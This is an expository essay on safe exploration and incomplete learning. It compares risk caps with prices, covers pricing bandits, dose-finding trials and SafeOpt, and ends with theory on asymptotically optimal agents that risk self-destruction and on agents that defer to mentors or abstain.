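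To see what this cap implies about the badness of a crossing, remove it and charge the planner an extra loss K for crossing instead. The expected payoff becomes

20x − 19x² − Kx,

and its slope is 20 − 38x − K. For the planner to stop at 0.05 voluntarily, the slope must be zero there, so K = 20 − 38 · 0.05 = 18.1. Using everything forever, if that were safe, would be worth 20. The cap therefore treats a crossing as if it did extra harm worth about nine tenths of the most the reservoir could ever yield. The loss already included in the calculation, the water forgone after a crossing at 0.05, is only 19 · 0.05 = 0.95.

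| Cap on total risk | Level reached | Expected value | Implied extra loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 19.6 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 18.1 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 3.24 | 12.4 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 4.96 | 4.8 |
| None | 0.526 | 5.26 | 0 |

It matters that the limit applies to total risk, for the same reason as in Moldovan and Abbeel's method, where each new plan carries a fresh risk. With a fresh 5 percent allowance in each period, a planner who survived at 0.05 could go on to 0.0975, then to 0.143, and reach 0.512 after fourteen periods. With an extra loss of 18.1 instead, a planner who has reached 0.05 safely would stop there, because going further isn't worthwhile.

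A cap can be the less cautious rule. Suppose the planner inherits a safe level of 0.6. The best plan is to stay there, which is worth 12. A learner that explores as far as a 5 percent cap allows would go to 0.62, which is worth 11.8.

### When a cap is the same as a price

Converting a cap into a price is a standard technique in optimization. It replaces the cap δ on the probability of crossing with a charge for exceeding it, and the task becomes to maximize

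expected payoff − K · (probability of crossing − δ).

The charge K is called a Lagrange multiplier. *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) applies this to mobile robots that must avoid obstacles. K is a penalty the robot incurs at the moment it fails. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the robot's dynamics and cost function, the right K gives exactly the same result as the cap.

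The conversion can fail when there are only a few options. *Vulcan* (2018) contains an example in which no penalty leads to the best choice under the cap. The following numbers show how this happens:

| Option | Payoff | Risk of failure | Payoff after a charge of K for failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| B | 3 | 5% | 3 − 0.05K |
| C | 10 | 10% | 10 − 0.1K |

B is the best option under a 5 percent cap. But no charge K makes B the best, because C beats B whenever K is below 140 and A beats B whenever K is above 60.

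Randomizing solves this problem. Tossing a coin to choose between A and C gives an average payoff of 5 and an overall risk of 5 percent, which is better than B and still within the cap. At K = 100, A and C are equally good, so the price works again. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) proves that a random choice between at most two policies is always enough in problems with a fixed number of steps. Anyone who wants the cap to hold after the toss will object, because half the time the system then runs a 10 percent risk. The small example needs no coin, because each additional bit of risk brings a smaller gain than the one before.

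Schmid and colleagues also warn that optimal policies under a cap can be "controversial". If all the safe actions have high costs, the policy may choose an action that will probably fail. Their policies must also track whether the system has already left the safe set. Once it has, the policy can no longer earn the reward for staying safe, so it minimizes cost without regard for safety.

In practice, engineers may have to find the right weight on the worst outcomes by trial. The method in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) starts with an initial weight, computes a plan, and tests it on fresh simulated scenarios to get a reliable upper bound on the probability of violation. It adjusts the weight until this bound falls within an accepted range or the allotted attempts run out.

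### The case for a cap and the case against

The best reason to use a cap is that nobody can say how much harm ruin would do. Injuring a patient or spoiling an aquifer does harm that the payoff function leaves out, and small errors in estimating that harm can greatly change the accepted risk. In the small example, an extra loss of 18.1 leads the planner to accept a 5 percent risk. Setting the loss 10 percent too low raises the risk to 9.8 percent, and setting it 10 percent too high lowers the risk to 0.2 percent. Choosing the wrong level lowers the average payoff by less than 0.05, so an economist could reply that the planner is nearly indifferent between them. But the people who depend on the reservoir may care more about the chance of losing it than about the average payoff.

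The extreme case is Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", which describes conditions under which the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite. No finite price is then high enough, but a cap still sets a definite limit. *Cost Risk Analysis*, a paper from the University of Hamburg, examines how well one method of pricing climate risk works given this theorem.

That method, cost-risk analysis, replaces a temperature target with a charge for the risk of exceeding it. FNK's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026), a notice from a Hamburg research unit, reports that the two approaches led to nearly the same outcomes when Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz compared them in a model of the economy and the climate. A key condition for this result, according to Avakumović's *Beyond Cost-risk Analysis* (2025), is that warming rises almost in proportion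 to cumulative emissions.

Avakumović and Blanz then added estimates of warming's damage to agriculture, labor productivity and health. These explained 58 percent of the risk captured by a target of staying below 2 degrees with 65 percent probability, and the remaining 42 percent represents harm that the estimates leave out. In the small example, by roughly the same accounting, the forgone water explains only 5 percent of the total loss implied by a 5 percent cap, so defending that cap requires believing that the payoff leaves out a great deal of harm.

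The main argument against a cap is that it ignores the benefit of taking the risk. Take two reservoirs with the same geology, where each unit of water is worth ten times as much at the second. If a crossing at either reservoir does outside harm of 18.1, a 5 percent cap is right for the first. At the second, the best level x solves 200 − 380x = 18.1, which gives 0.479. Holding the second reservoir at 0.05 loses about 35 in expected value, almost twice the outside harm that the cap guards against. A cap can also be too lax. If a crossing at the first reservoir did outside harm of more than 20, the planner should stay at 0.

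Caps can also lead a planner to reject useful information. Suppose a treatment has a benefit of 10 and a 4 percent chance of being unsafe, while a harmless alternative has a benefit of 1. A 5 percent cap allows the treatment. If a free test could show in advance whether the treatment was safe, the cap would force a switch to the alternative in 4 percent of cases, and the average benefit would drop from 10 to 9.64. A planner who maximises benefit under the cap would refuse the test, even though it would prevent every injury. With a price on injuries instead of a cap, the test can never make the planner worse off, because the planner can ignore the result.

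A cap may even be impossible to meet. If past actions have already created an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, no policy can satisfy a 5 percent cap. The cap then gives no guidance on what to do next, while a price still ranks the remaining options. Schmid and colleagues recommend checking whether the cap can be met before trying to solve the problem.

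## When does caution mean never finding out?

A planner who survives the jump to 0.526 in the small example stays there forever and never learns how much further it could have gone. SafeOpt also stops enlarging its safe set at some point, and the best setting may lie outside that set. Economists call this incomplete learning, meaning that the decision maker stops gaining information before knowing the truth that matters for the choice. In 1991, Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton, Christopher Harris and Bruno Jullien called learning adequate if the decision maker eventually does as well as someone who knows the truth.

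Adequate learning can leave a lot unknown. Suppose ordinary pollution damage makes 0.4 the best level even for a planner with no catastrophe to fear, and 0.4 has turned out to be safe. A planner who stays at 0.4 never finds the threshold and loses nothing by it. (Some economists call any remaining ignorance incomplete learning, whether or not it matters.)

Learning can remain incomplete for three reasons. Information may not be worth gathering, the action that looks best may yield no information, or the actions that would yield it may be forbidden.

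### Information that costs too much

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a shop that can charge one of two prices and doesn't know how many customers would buy at each. It shows that even with endless customers, an owner who experiments optimally settles on the worse price with positive probability.

Suppose the usual price earns an average of 0.5 per customer. At a new price, each sale earns 1, and the owner thinks it equally likely that 60 percent or 30 percent of customers would buy. If the first five customers refuse, the owner's belief that the new price is better falls from 50 percent to 5.7 percent. Another trial loses 0.2 on average if the new price is worse. If it is better, it earns an extra 0.1 per customer, which is worth 2 in total with a discount factor of 0.95 per customer. Even if the next customer could settle the question, the expected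 gain would be 0.057 × 2, or about 0.11, and the expected loss 0.943 × 0.2, or about 0.19. The owner should therefore return to the usual price for good. But if the new price is better, five refusals in a row still happen 1 percent of the time, so the owner has at least a 1 percent chance of abandoning it by mistake and would not discover the mistake from later sales at the usual price.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, show that under broad conditions the decision maker's beliefs converge but may stop short of the truth. Learning everything is optimal in some cases and not in others. Aghion and colleagues found that this depends heavily on local properties of the payoff, such as smoothness. If the payoff is a smooth curve, a tiny experiment that barely lowers the payoff can show which way to move. In the reservoir, the payoff is smooth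 up to the threshold and then collapses, so the planner learns nothing from small experiments about what lies ahead.

Loertscher and McLennan (2012), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, list several situations in which a decision maker may stop experimenting, one of which closely fits the threshold planner. In that situation, an action that yields no information lies at the edge of the available choices, and moving away from it brings information and expected losses that are both proportional to the distance. For the planner, this action is staying at the highest safe level. At 0.526, going higher would gain 20 per unit if it were safe, but under the stopping rule the expected loss is 19 × 0.526/0.474, or about 21.1 per unit. For small steps, the ratio of gain to loss does not depend on the size of the step, so the planner cannot make the experiment worthwhile by making it smaller.

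For a survivor resting at 0.526, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.526 and 1, so on average 0.237 of safe room is never used. The table gives this average for other resting levels, along with the value of learning the threshold without risk.

| Resting level | Reason for stopping there | Average unused room | Value of learning the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 5 percent cap on total risk | 0.475 | 9.5 |
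| 0.526 | Best plan from 0 | 0.237 | 4.7 |
| 0.6 | Inherited level | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | Inherited level | 0.05 | 1 |

The survivor at 0.526 has a reservoir worth 10.5 and would gain 45 percent from knowing the threshold. Before the jump, the planner expects 5.26, compared with 10.03 for one who can see the threshold. Of this 4.76 difference, 2.52 comes from jumps that end in ruin and almost as much, 2.24, comes from room left unused after a successful jump.

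### Actions that teach nothing

Rothschild's shop has only two prices. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, showed that a shop can get stuck even when it can choose any price and so experiment with very small changes. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, worked out how this happens in a simple case.

A seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. At price p, the chance that a customer buys is either 1.4 − 0.9p (the steep curve) or 0.8 − 0.3p (the flat curve). The best price is 0.78 if the curve is steep and 1.33 if it is flat. At a price of 1, both curves give a 50 percent chance of a sale, so whether a customer buys at that price is not evidence for either curve. Harrison and colleagues call such a price uninformative.

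Suppose the seller always charges the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer. If the seller thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the flat curve is correct, the average of the two curves is 1 − 0.5p, and the seller charges exactly 1. At that price half of customers buy under either curve, so the seller's forecasts are accurate, but the seller learns nothing from the next customer and keeps the same belief and price. The price is wrong whichever curve is correct, and the seller forgoes 8 percent of the possible profit under the steep curve and 6 percent under the flat one.

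A seller who starts with a different belief can drift into this trap. With even odds at the start, the seller charges 0.92, where the chance of a sale is 57.5 percent under the steep curve and 52.5 percent under the flat one. A refusal raises the seller's belief in the flat curve to 52.8 percent and the price to 0.93. The two chances of a sale get closer together as the price approaches 1, so the seller learns less from each customer. Harrison and colleagues prove that with straight demand curves the belief in the flat curve can never jump past two thirds, so from even odds it must end at either zero or two thirds. A Bayesian's expected future belief always equals the present one, so the chance of ending at two thirds must be 0.5 divided by 2/3, or 75 percent. The seller is certain to get stuck if the flat curve is correct, and has a one-half chance of getting stuck if the steep one is.

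In simulations, the seller had lost the equivalent of 27 customers' profit after 500 customers, and the loss kept growing in proportion to time. Harrison and colleagues also tried two curved demand functions that cross at a price of 0.95. With these curves, the best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief changes, so the seller never charges 0.95 and the total loss levels off. This kind of seller therefore learns only if the demand curves happen to have the right shapes.

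A seller who looks ahead can escape the trap cheaply. Charging 1.05 instead of 1 at the trap lowers expected profit by only a quarter of a percent and makes the chance of a sale differ by three percentage points between the curves. A seller who charged 0.5 whenever the belief came close to two thirds lost only about four customers' worth of profit out of 2,000. The threshold planner also learns nothing by standing still, but has no experiment of this kind.

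McLennan showed in 1984 that the optimal policy can leave a seller in the trap even when the seller gives the future some weight. Near the uninformative price, the expected loss from a small price change shrinks with the square of the change, but so does the information it yields. Making the experiment smaller therefore doesn't improve the trade-off between loss and information, and an impatient enough seller may not find any experiment worthwhile.

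Loertscher and McLennan extend this result beyond two possible truths. They explain that the seller experiments less near the trap, so the seller's belief moves less there. Suppose each customer is equally likely to raise or lower the distance between the belief and the trap by half. The average distance doesn't change, but one move in each direction multiplies the distance by 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. Over many customers, the distance will almost certainly shrink towards zero.

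Recent theory suggests that such traps are common. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) study someone who chooses x and tries to learn both numbers in y = α + βx, observed with noise. Someone who settles on one x learns the height of the line there but not its slope. Suppose their choice of x varies smoothly with their beliefs and changes when they revise their estimate of the slope, even if the outcome they predict stays the same. Then, for almost every true line in a broad class, the probability of learning both numbers is zero. They may end up permanently over- or underconfident about the effect of x even if they did not start out dogmatic.

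The sequel, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026), covers decision makers who value information and plan ahead optimally. It proves that wrong beliefs can persist at every discount factor below one, so only infinite patience justifies learning everything. A seller who starts out fairly sure of a belief close to a self-confirming error will very probably stay near that error.

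In the small example, even an infinitely patient threshold planner who survives would leave half of the range unexplored. A patient seller can weigh a small, one-time loss of profit from a price experiment against gains that last forever, but crossing the threshold eliminates all later payoffs, which matter more to a more patient planner.

A decision maker who has stopped learning may stay stuck even when the world changes. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, consider someone who repeatedly estimates an effect, such as the response to a drug's dose, and acts as if the estimate were exact. Small deliberate variations in the dose can prevent a trap in which learning stops, but similar fluctuations in the true effect do not. The true effect has to drift away from the trap faster than a critical rate. They also show that discarding old data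 can help, because a long record of uninformative observations otherwise keeps the estimate from changing. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) finds that under some conditions there is a "trap region" of starting beliefs from which it is optimal never to acquire information. If the same decision maker started outside that region, they would keep coming back to acquire more information indefinitely.

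### Evidence beyond an unsafe gap

SafeOpt stops when it cannot show, to its standard of proof, that any further setting is safe, not when trials become too expensive or uninformative. Suppose a patient's response to stimulation must not fall below 5 points and can change by at most 2 points per milliampere. The response first peaks at 7 points at 3 milliamperes, falls below 5 just above 4 milliamperes, recovers to 5 at 5 milliamperes and reaches 8 at 6.5. SafeOpt starts at 3 milliamperes and finds the peak of 7, but it never finds the 8 because it cannot show that any setting beyond the dip is safe.

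More measurements can't help. To certify the setting at 5.2 from the one at 3.8, SafeOpt would need a response of at least 5 + 2 × 1.4 = 7.8 at 3.8. But a response that high would also guarantee at least 5 points at every setting in between, and some of those are unsafe. So if the slope limit is correct and there is only one variable, SafeOpt can never use the slope rule to cross an unsafe gap, however narrow. With two variables, there may be a safe way around the gap.

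*BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling unstable combustion, shows this with a test function that is safe between 0.5 and 9 and again between 12.5 and 15. The best setting, 14, is in the upper region. SafeOpt started in the lower region, found the best point there and never reached the upper region. It could have found 14 if the seed set had included a few points nearby.

Because of gaps like this, Sui and colleagues measured SafeOpt only against the best reachable setting, and ten years later Tokmak and colleagues used the same kind of benchmark. *GoSafe* (2021) does search for separate safe regions, but it relies on backup controls that can rescue the system during a trial.

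Simplifying the search can create further barriers. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) makes problems with many variables manageable by running SafeOpt along one straight line at a time. If the safe region is U-shaped, SafeOpt can follow it around the bend, but the line method can fail to find the best setting. According to the paper, this should matter little in practice if there are no unsafe settings close to the best one.

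A gap causes a different kind of loss from measurement error. In the gauge example, readings accurate to within 0.03 left the levels between 0.87 and 0.9 uncertified. A more accurate gauge would shrink that band, but it would not make a safe region behind a gap reachable. The threshold planner's prior gives an expected unused room of 0.237, but SafeOpt's theorem holds f fixed and puts no probabilities on what lies beyond the gap, so it gives no expected loss. The setting SafeOpt misses could be slightly better than the one it finds or a hundred times better.

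In *Guarantees in Price Experimentation*, Malladi (2025) bounds a similar loss for a cautious seller. The seller knows the smallest and largest amounts by which sales can fall when the price rises by one unit, and wants the best guaranteed profit. The best policy is to price as if sales would fall at the fastest possible rate from the last observed point. Sales usually fall less than this, so the seller raises the price again. Prices and profits rise step by step, much as SafeOpt's safe set grows. If the price ever rises after the first period, it never exceeds the price that a fully informed seller would charge.

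If b and B are the smallest and largest possible rates of decline, the seller's long-run profit is at least 4bB/(b + B)² of the informed seller's. This guarantee is 75 percent when b = 0.3 and B = 0.9, and 33 percent when B is ten times b. At worst, in the first case, the seller stops at a price of 0.5 with sales of 0.45, although a price of 1 would bring sales of 0.3 and a third more profit. Trying the higher price for a single period would reveal this, and would not be catastrophic if it failed. But a seller who judges every plan by its worst case gives no weight to the possibility that the higher price will earn more.

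### Optimal beforehand, regrettable afterwards

The survivor at 0.526 knows that the threshold is higher, because stopping exactly there would be an extraordinary coincidence. Going another 0.1 has a 79 percent chance of being safe, but it would still be a mistake, because it is worth 10.0 on average and staying put is worth 10.5.

Suppose a thousand managers with separate reservoirs all follow the best plan from 0. About 526 of them ruin their reservoirs, and the other 474 leave safe room unused. Once the thresholds were known, the first group would look too bold and the second too cautious, even though no other plan would have done better on average. Hindsight is therefore a poor test of whether stopping was a mistake. A better test is whether another policy, chosen with the same information, would have had a higher expected payoff.

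Rothschild's owner passes this test despite sometimes choosing the worse price. Harrison and colleagues' seller fails it if enough customers are still to come, because a few deliberate price changes would have earned many times what they cost.

Whether SafeOpt is right to stop at the gap depends on the objective. If the rule is never to try a setting without proof that it is safe, stopping is correct. A physician who weighs harms and benefits might disagree. Suppose the physician thinks 6.5 milliamperes has a 90 percent chance of being safe and, if safe, would improve every later session by 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected gain is 0.9 × 20 = 18 points. Given the 10 percent chance that the setting is unsafe, refusing the trial is right only if the resulting harm would be worth more than 180 points. The harm may well be that large, but SafeOpt does not weigh it against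 the expected gain.

### Finding the right dose

An ethical rule, not an economic calculation, limits experimentation in early cancer trials. Researchers use phase I trials to find the maximum tolerated dose, at which the chance of a severe toxic reaction is close to a target. *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (2025) gives 20 or 30 percent as typical targets. They can't avoid all toxicity, because a dose with no risk would often give the patient little chance of benefit.

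Many designs follow the principle, set out in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (2010), that each patient should receive the dose the researchers would have recommended if the trial had ended with the previous patient. This seems obviously right for the patient, but it conflicts with finding the best dose. In *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies* (2010), Azriel, Mandel and Rinott prove that no design is guaranteed to settle permanently on the right dose for every toxicity curve that rises with the dose. Their name for the conflict comes from Bartroff and Lai's *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications* (2010).

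The proof compares two curves that differ at only one dose. Suppose the target is 20 percent and dose 2 has a toxicity of 15 percent on both curves. Dose 3 has a toxicity of 40 percent on curve A and 22 percent on curve B, so dose 2 is right for A and dose 3 is right for B. A design that works for A must, with positive probability, reach a point after which it gives everyone dose 2. From then on, the patients' responses are equally likely under both curves, so they provide no evidence about which curve is true. The earlier responses that led there are also possible under both curves, so the design has a positive probability of settling on dose 2 when B is true.

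For example, two of the first three patients on dose 3 might have toxic reactions, which happens about one time in nine on curve B. If the trial then moves to dose 2 and about 15 percent of patients there have reactions, there is no reason to return to dose 3. The estimate for dose 3 stays at 67 percent, three times the true rate.

Strong assumptions about the curve's shape can remove the problem. If a single unknown number determines the whole curve, responses at dose 2 also reveal the toxicity of dose 3. The continual reassessment method relies on this assumption and fits such a curve to all the data. Azriel and colleagues note that the method is sure to find the right dose only for certain curves.

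They recommend giving each patient either the dose that seems just below the target or the one that seems just above it. In one version, the k-th patient for whom the same pair comes up gets the less promising dose with probability 1/k. About 5 of the first 100 such patients and 7 or 8 of the first 1,000 would receive it. Their share shrinks towards zero, but their number grows without limit, so data on both doses keep accumulating. The estimate is then certain to converge on the right dose, and the chance that the next patient receives it approaches one.

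This remedy works because a toxic reaction, though serious, doesn't end the trial. Sui and colleagues exclude such methods from their own problem because those methods sample on both sides of the limit.

Real trials usually have 50 or fewer patients, which is too few for long-run guarantees to matter much. Azriel and colleagues simulated six designs with up to 500 patients. With a target of 20 percent, the table shows the results after 50 patients for the continual reassessment method and a design by Hari Mukerjee that always treats one patient with each of the two closest doses.

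| Toxicity curve | Design | Trials that identified the right dose | Patients who received the right dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steep | Continual reassessment | 59% | 44% |
| Steep | Mukerjee | 62% | 38% |
| Shallow | Continual reassessment | 27% | 21% |
| Shallow | Mukerjee | 34% | 24% |

On the steep curve, continual reassessment treated more of its patients correctly but identified the right dose slightly less often. On the shallow curve, which its assumed shape fitted badly, it did worse on both counts. *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (2012) warns that with about 20 patients and six or more doses, no design should be expected to find the right dose more than half the time.

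Missing the right dose matters less if a neighboring dose is nearly as good. *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2010) therefore proposes a weaker standard, similar to adequate learning, under which a design should eventually choose a dose whose toxicity is within a stated distance of the target. With a target of 20 percent and a distance of 6 points, it may settle on any dose with toxicity between 14 and 26 percent. Only the right dose qualifies if toxicity rises steeply with dose, but two may qualify if it rises slowly, and the trial may then never find out which is closer to the target.

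## Can a learner discover everything and survive?

A designer who wants to rule out incomplete learning might require an agent to end up acting optimally in any environment. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that, under one assumption about the true environment, an agent that meets this requirement will eventually either cause its own destruction or lose the ability to do so.

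### Optimal from inside a trap

At each step, the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. It is computable if a program can calculate these probabilities to any desired accuracy. The environment never resets. After a history h, the value V(h) of the agent's policy is its expected discounted reward from then on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. V*(h) is the highest value any policy could have after h.

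Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined two standards in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

V*(h) − V(h) → 0

as the history gets longer. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero.

As with the rover stuck in a crater, the comparison starts from the agent's current state. Suppose the threshold in the small example is at 0.8. A planner that took everything in the first period and ruined the resource will earn nothing whatever it does next, so V* and V are both zero and the planner counts as optimal. A planner that survives at 0.526 and stays there has a value of 0.526 when 0.8 is available. Its V stays below V*, so it never counts as optimal.

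Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that an asymptotically optimal agent has no incentive to avoid traps and must even explore all of them, in case one contains "hidden treasure". Sublinear regret is a stricter standard, because it compares the agent's performance with the best that was possible from the beginning, but no agent can guarantee it in general environments. Cohen and colleagues' result is striking because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker standard, yet an agent that meets it is still doomed.

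### Why the agent must try everything

Under the No Heaven assumption, no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal rewards forever, though the agent may still get the maximum reward now and then. Without this assumption, an agent that was already doing almost perfectly could stop exploring.

The proof is by contradiction. It is easiest to follow for a plan with a single step, such as pressing a button.

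1. Suppose the agent comes across the button infinitely often but presses it only twelve times in all.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the thirteenth press and pays the maximum reward forever after it. This environment is also computable, so the agent must become optimal there too.
3. The agent never presses a thirteenth time. Its experiences are therefore the same in both environments, and so is its behavior.
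4. In the second environment, the best possible value is 1 whenever the agent is at the button. The agent's own value stays below 1 by some fixed margin, because it never leaves the part that matches the true environment, where there is no heaven. The gap doesn't close, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal after all.

The argument works for any number in place of twelve, so the agent must press the button infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend it to longer plans one step at a time, showing that the agent carries out every computable plan infinitely often from every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. If a plan causes some event with probability at least ε, the chance that the event has not happened after N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is 37 percent after 1,000 attempts and 0.005 percent after 10,000.

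An event is accessible if there is always another recognizable opportunity to cause it with at least some fixed probability. The theorem is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The event could be the agent's destruction or the collapse of a fishery it manages. If destruction becomes inaccessible before it happens, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world can normally destroy itself. Being unable to destroy itself does not make a chess program less capable. A similar theorem covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but only for opportunities that keep recurring with a positive long-run frequency.

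One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but he couldn't rule it out without jumping. An asymptotically optimal agent that keeps getting the chance to jump will eventually jump.

### Agents with narrower guarantees

Agents of this kind exist in theory. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed one called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. It is strongly asymptotically optimal as long as it gives almost no weight to rewards beyond some fixed distance in the future. But Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no asymptotically optimal agent can be computable, so the theorem applies only to idealized agents that no one could build. It also doesn't specify when the destruction happens, which could be a billion steps away.

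The theorem may not apply to an agent with a narrower guarantee, because the proof requires the guarantee to cover the imaginary second environment too. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) gives a guarantee for finite and compact classes of environments. If pressing the button is fatal in every environment in the class, the agent never has to press it.

However, a small class of environments is not always safe. Suppose the class contains only two. Opening a door brings a reward of 1 forever in the first and 0 forever in the second, while leaving it shut brings 0.5 in either. An agent that never opens the door would fall short by 0.5 forever in the first environment, so an agent that is asymptotically optimal in both must open it. In the second environment, that agent then gets nothing forever but still counts as optimal. A guarantee of asymptotic optimality is therefore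 safe when the agent knows that opening a dangerous door can't bring a better reward than leaving it shut.

The theorem does not apply to the economists' planner either, because the planner maximizes expected payoff under a prior and accepts that it may never learn the truth. Cohen and colleagues give an example. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50 percent chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay rises to 99 percent. Another attempt would be worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops for good. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

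### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor do the exploring. Mentee begins with one prior over all computable environments and another over the ways the mentor might act. At each step, it hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects its beliefs to change from watching the mentor for a while. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

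Proofs show that Mentee's probability of handing control to its mentor goes to zero and that its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee's priors contain finite uncertainty, so it would run out of things to learn if it kept deferring at a steady rate. Once it has learned all it can from the mentor, it can predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn, and it would change its own policy if that earned less.

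Mentee is again compared with a mentor who starts from Mentee's current situation, so a trapped Mentee only has to do as well as a mentor who takes over inside the trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe. Mentee could still destroy itself while acting on its own beliefs if they are wrong about something the mentor never tried.

In a test on a 10-by-10 grid with traps that deducted 30 points per step forever, Mentee did better than Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into a trap. Mentee deferred to its mentor in about 7 percent of steps. It also did better than the mentor, which knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. This knowledge gave Mentee a large advantage over the other agents, so the test shows the value of a well-informed mentor more than the quality of Mentee's learning.

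*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) deals with catastrophe directly. In each round, an agent faces a situation and takes an action that has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The product of these probabilities over all rounds is the agent's chance of surviving throughout. The agent never sees the probabilities, but it can ask a mentor what to do. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

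The requirement is that total regret goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Sublinear regret would be far too weak. If the risk per round were 1/√T, the average risk would go to zero, but with T = 10,000 the agent would face a 1 percent risk in every round and would almost certainly not survive them all.

Their first result is that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections and uses a coin toss to decide which of two actions is right in each, so the agent learns nothing about one section by asking about another. If there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent never asks about at least 90 percent of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of these. Even if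 a wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

To avoid this result, the agent needs two things. It must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn from examples. It also needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, which means that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation adds at most L times the distance between the two situations to the risk. Their algorithm works as follows:

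1. Keep a weight for each candidate policy and choose a policy at random according to the weights.
2. If the mentor has recommended the chosen policy's action in a situation close to the present one, take that action. Otherwise, ask the mentor.
3. Now and then, ask the mentor anyway and lower the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.

The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the learner limits the harm from each one by asking in unfamiliar situations. With n features describing each situation, the regret falls slowly to zero, roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of rounds with a question does too, like T^(−1/(4n+2)). Halving the bound on the share of questions takes 64 times as many rounds with one feature and more than 4 trillion times as many with ten.

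The later paper by Plaut and colleagues builds on this algorithm to guarantee high rewards as well. It compares the agent with a mentor who might never have entered the crater, and its proof splits the agent's shortfall into two parts. One comes from ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have, and the other from acting worse than the mentor would in those situations. An algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe keeps both parts small.

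Local generalization is another smoothness assumption, and it fails where risk jumps suddenly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 and 3.1 millimeter spots on an X-ray, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimeters, a description based on size alone would make two very different cases look alike. They reply that a better description would place the two cases far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this description, but it needs a reliable way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. They acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar cases is still a major open problem. The mentor must also be safe, since the agent only learns to be about as safe as the mentor. If no safe mentor exists for some use of AI, they suggest that it may be better to avoid that use.

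### Declining to act

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the agent can abstain, for a reward of 0, or follow a ready-made policy, whose reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The policy's reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar, and is known to be positive in the most familiar one.

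This agent has to be cautious, because an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution can fail if every situation is very unfamiliar, because the agent then has no safe place to start learning and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

The algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situations and always abstains outside it. For T rounds, the distance to the boundary is ln T, or about 14 for a million rounds. The algorithm divides the inside into small boxes and acts in each box until the evidence shows that acting there does harm. Regret is sublinear as long as the situations come independently from one fixed distribution.

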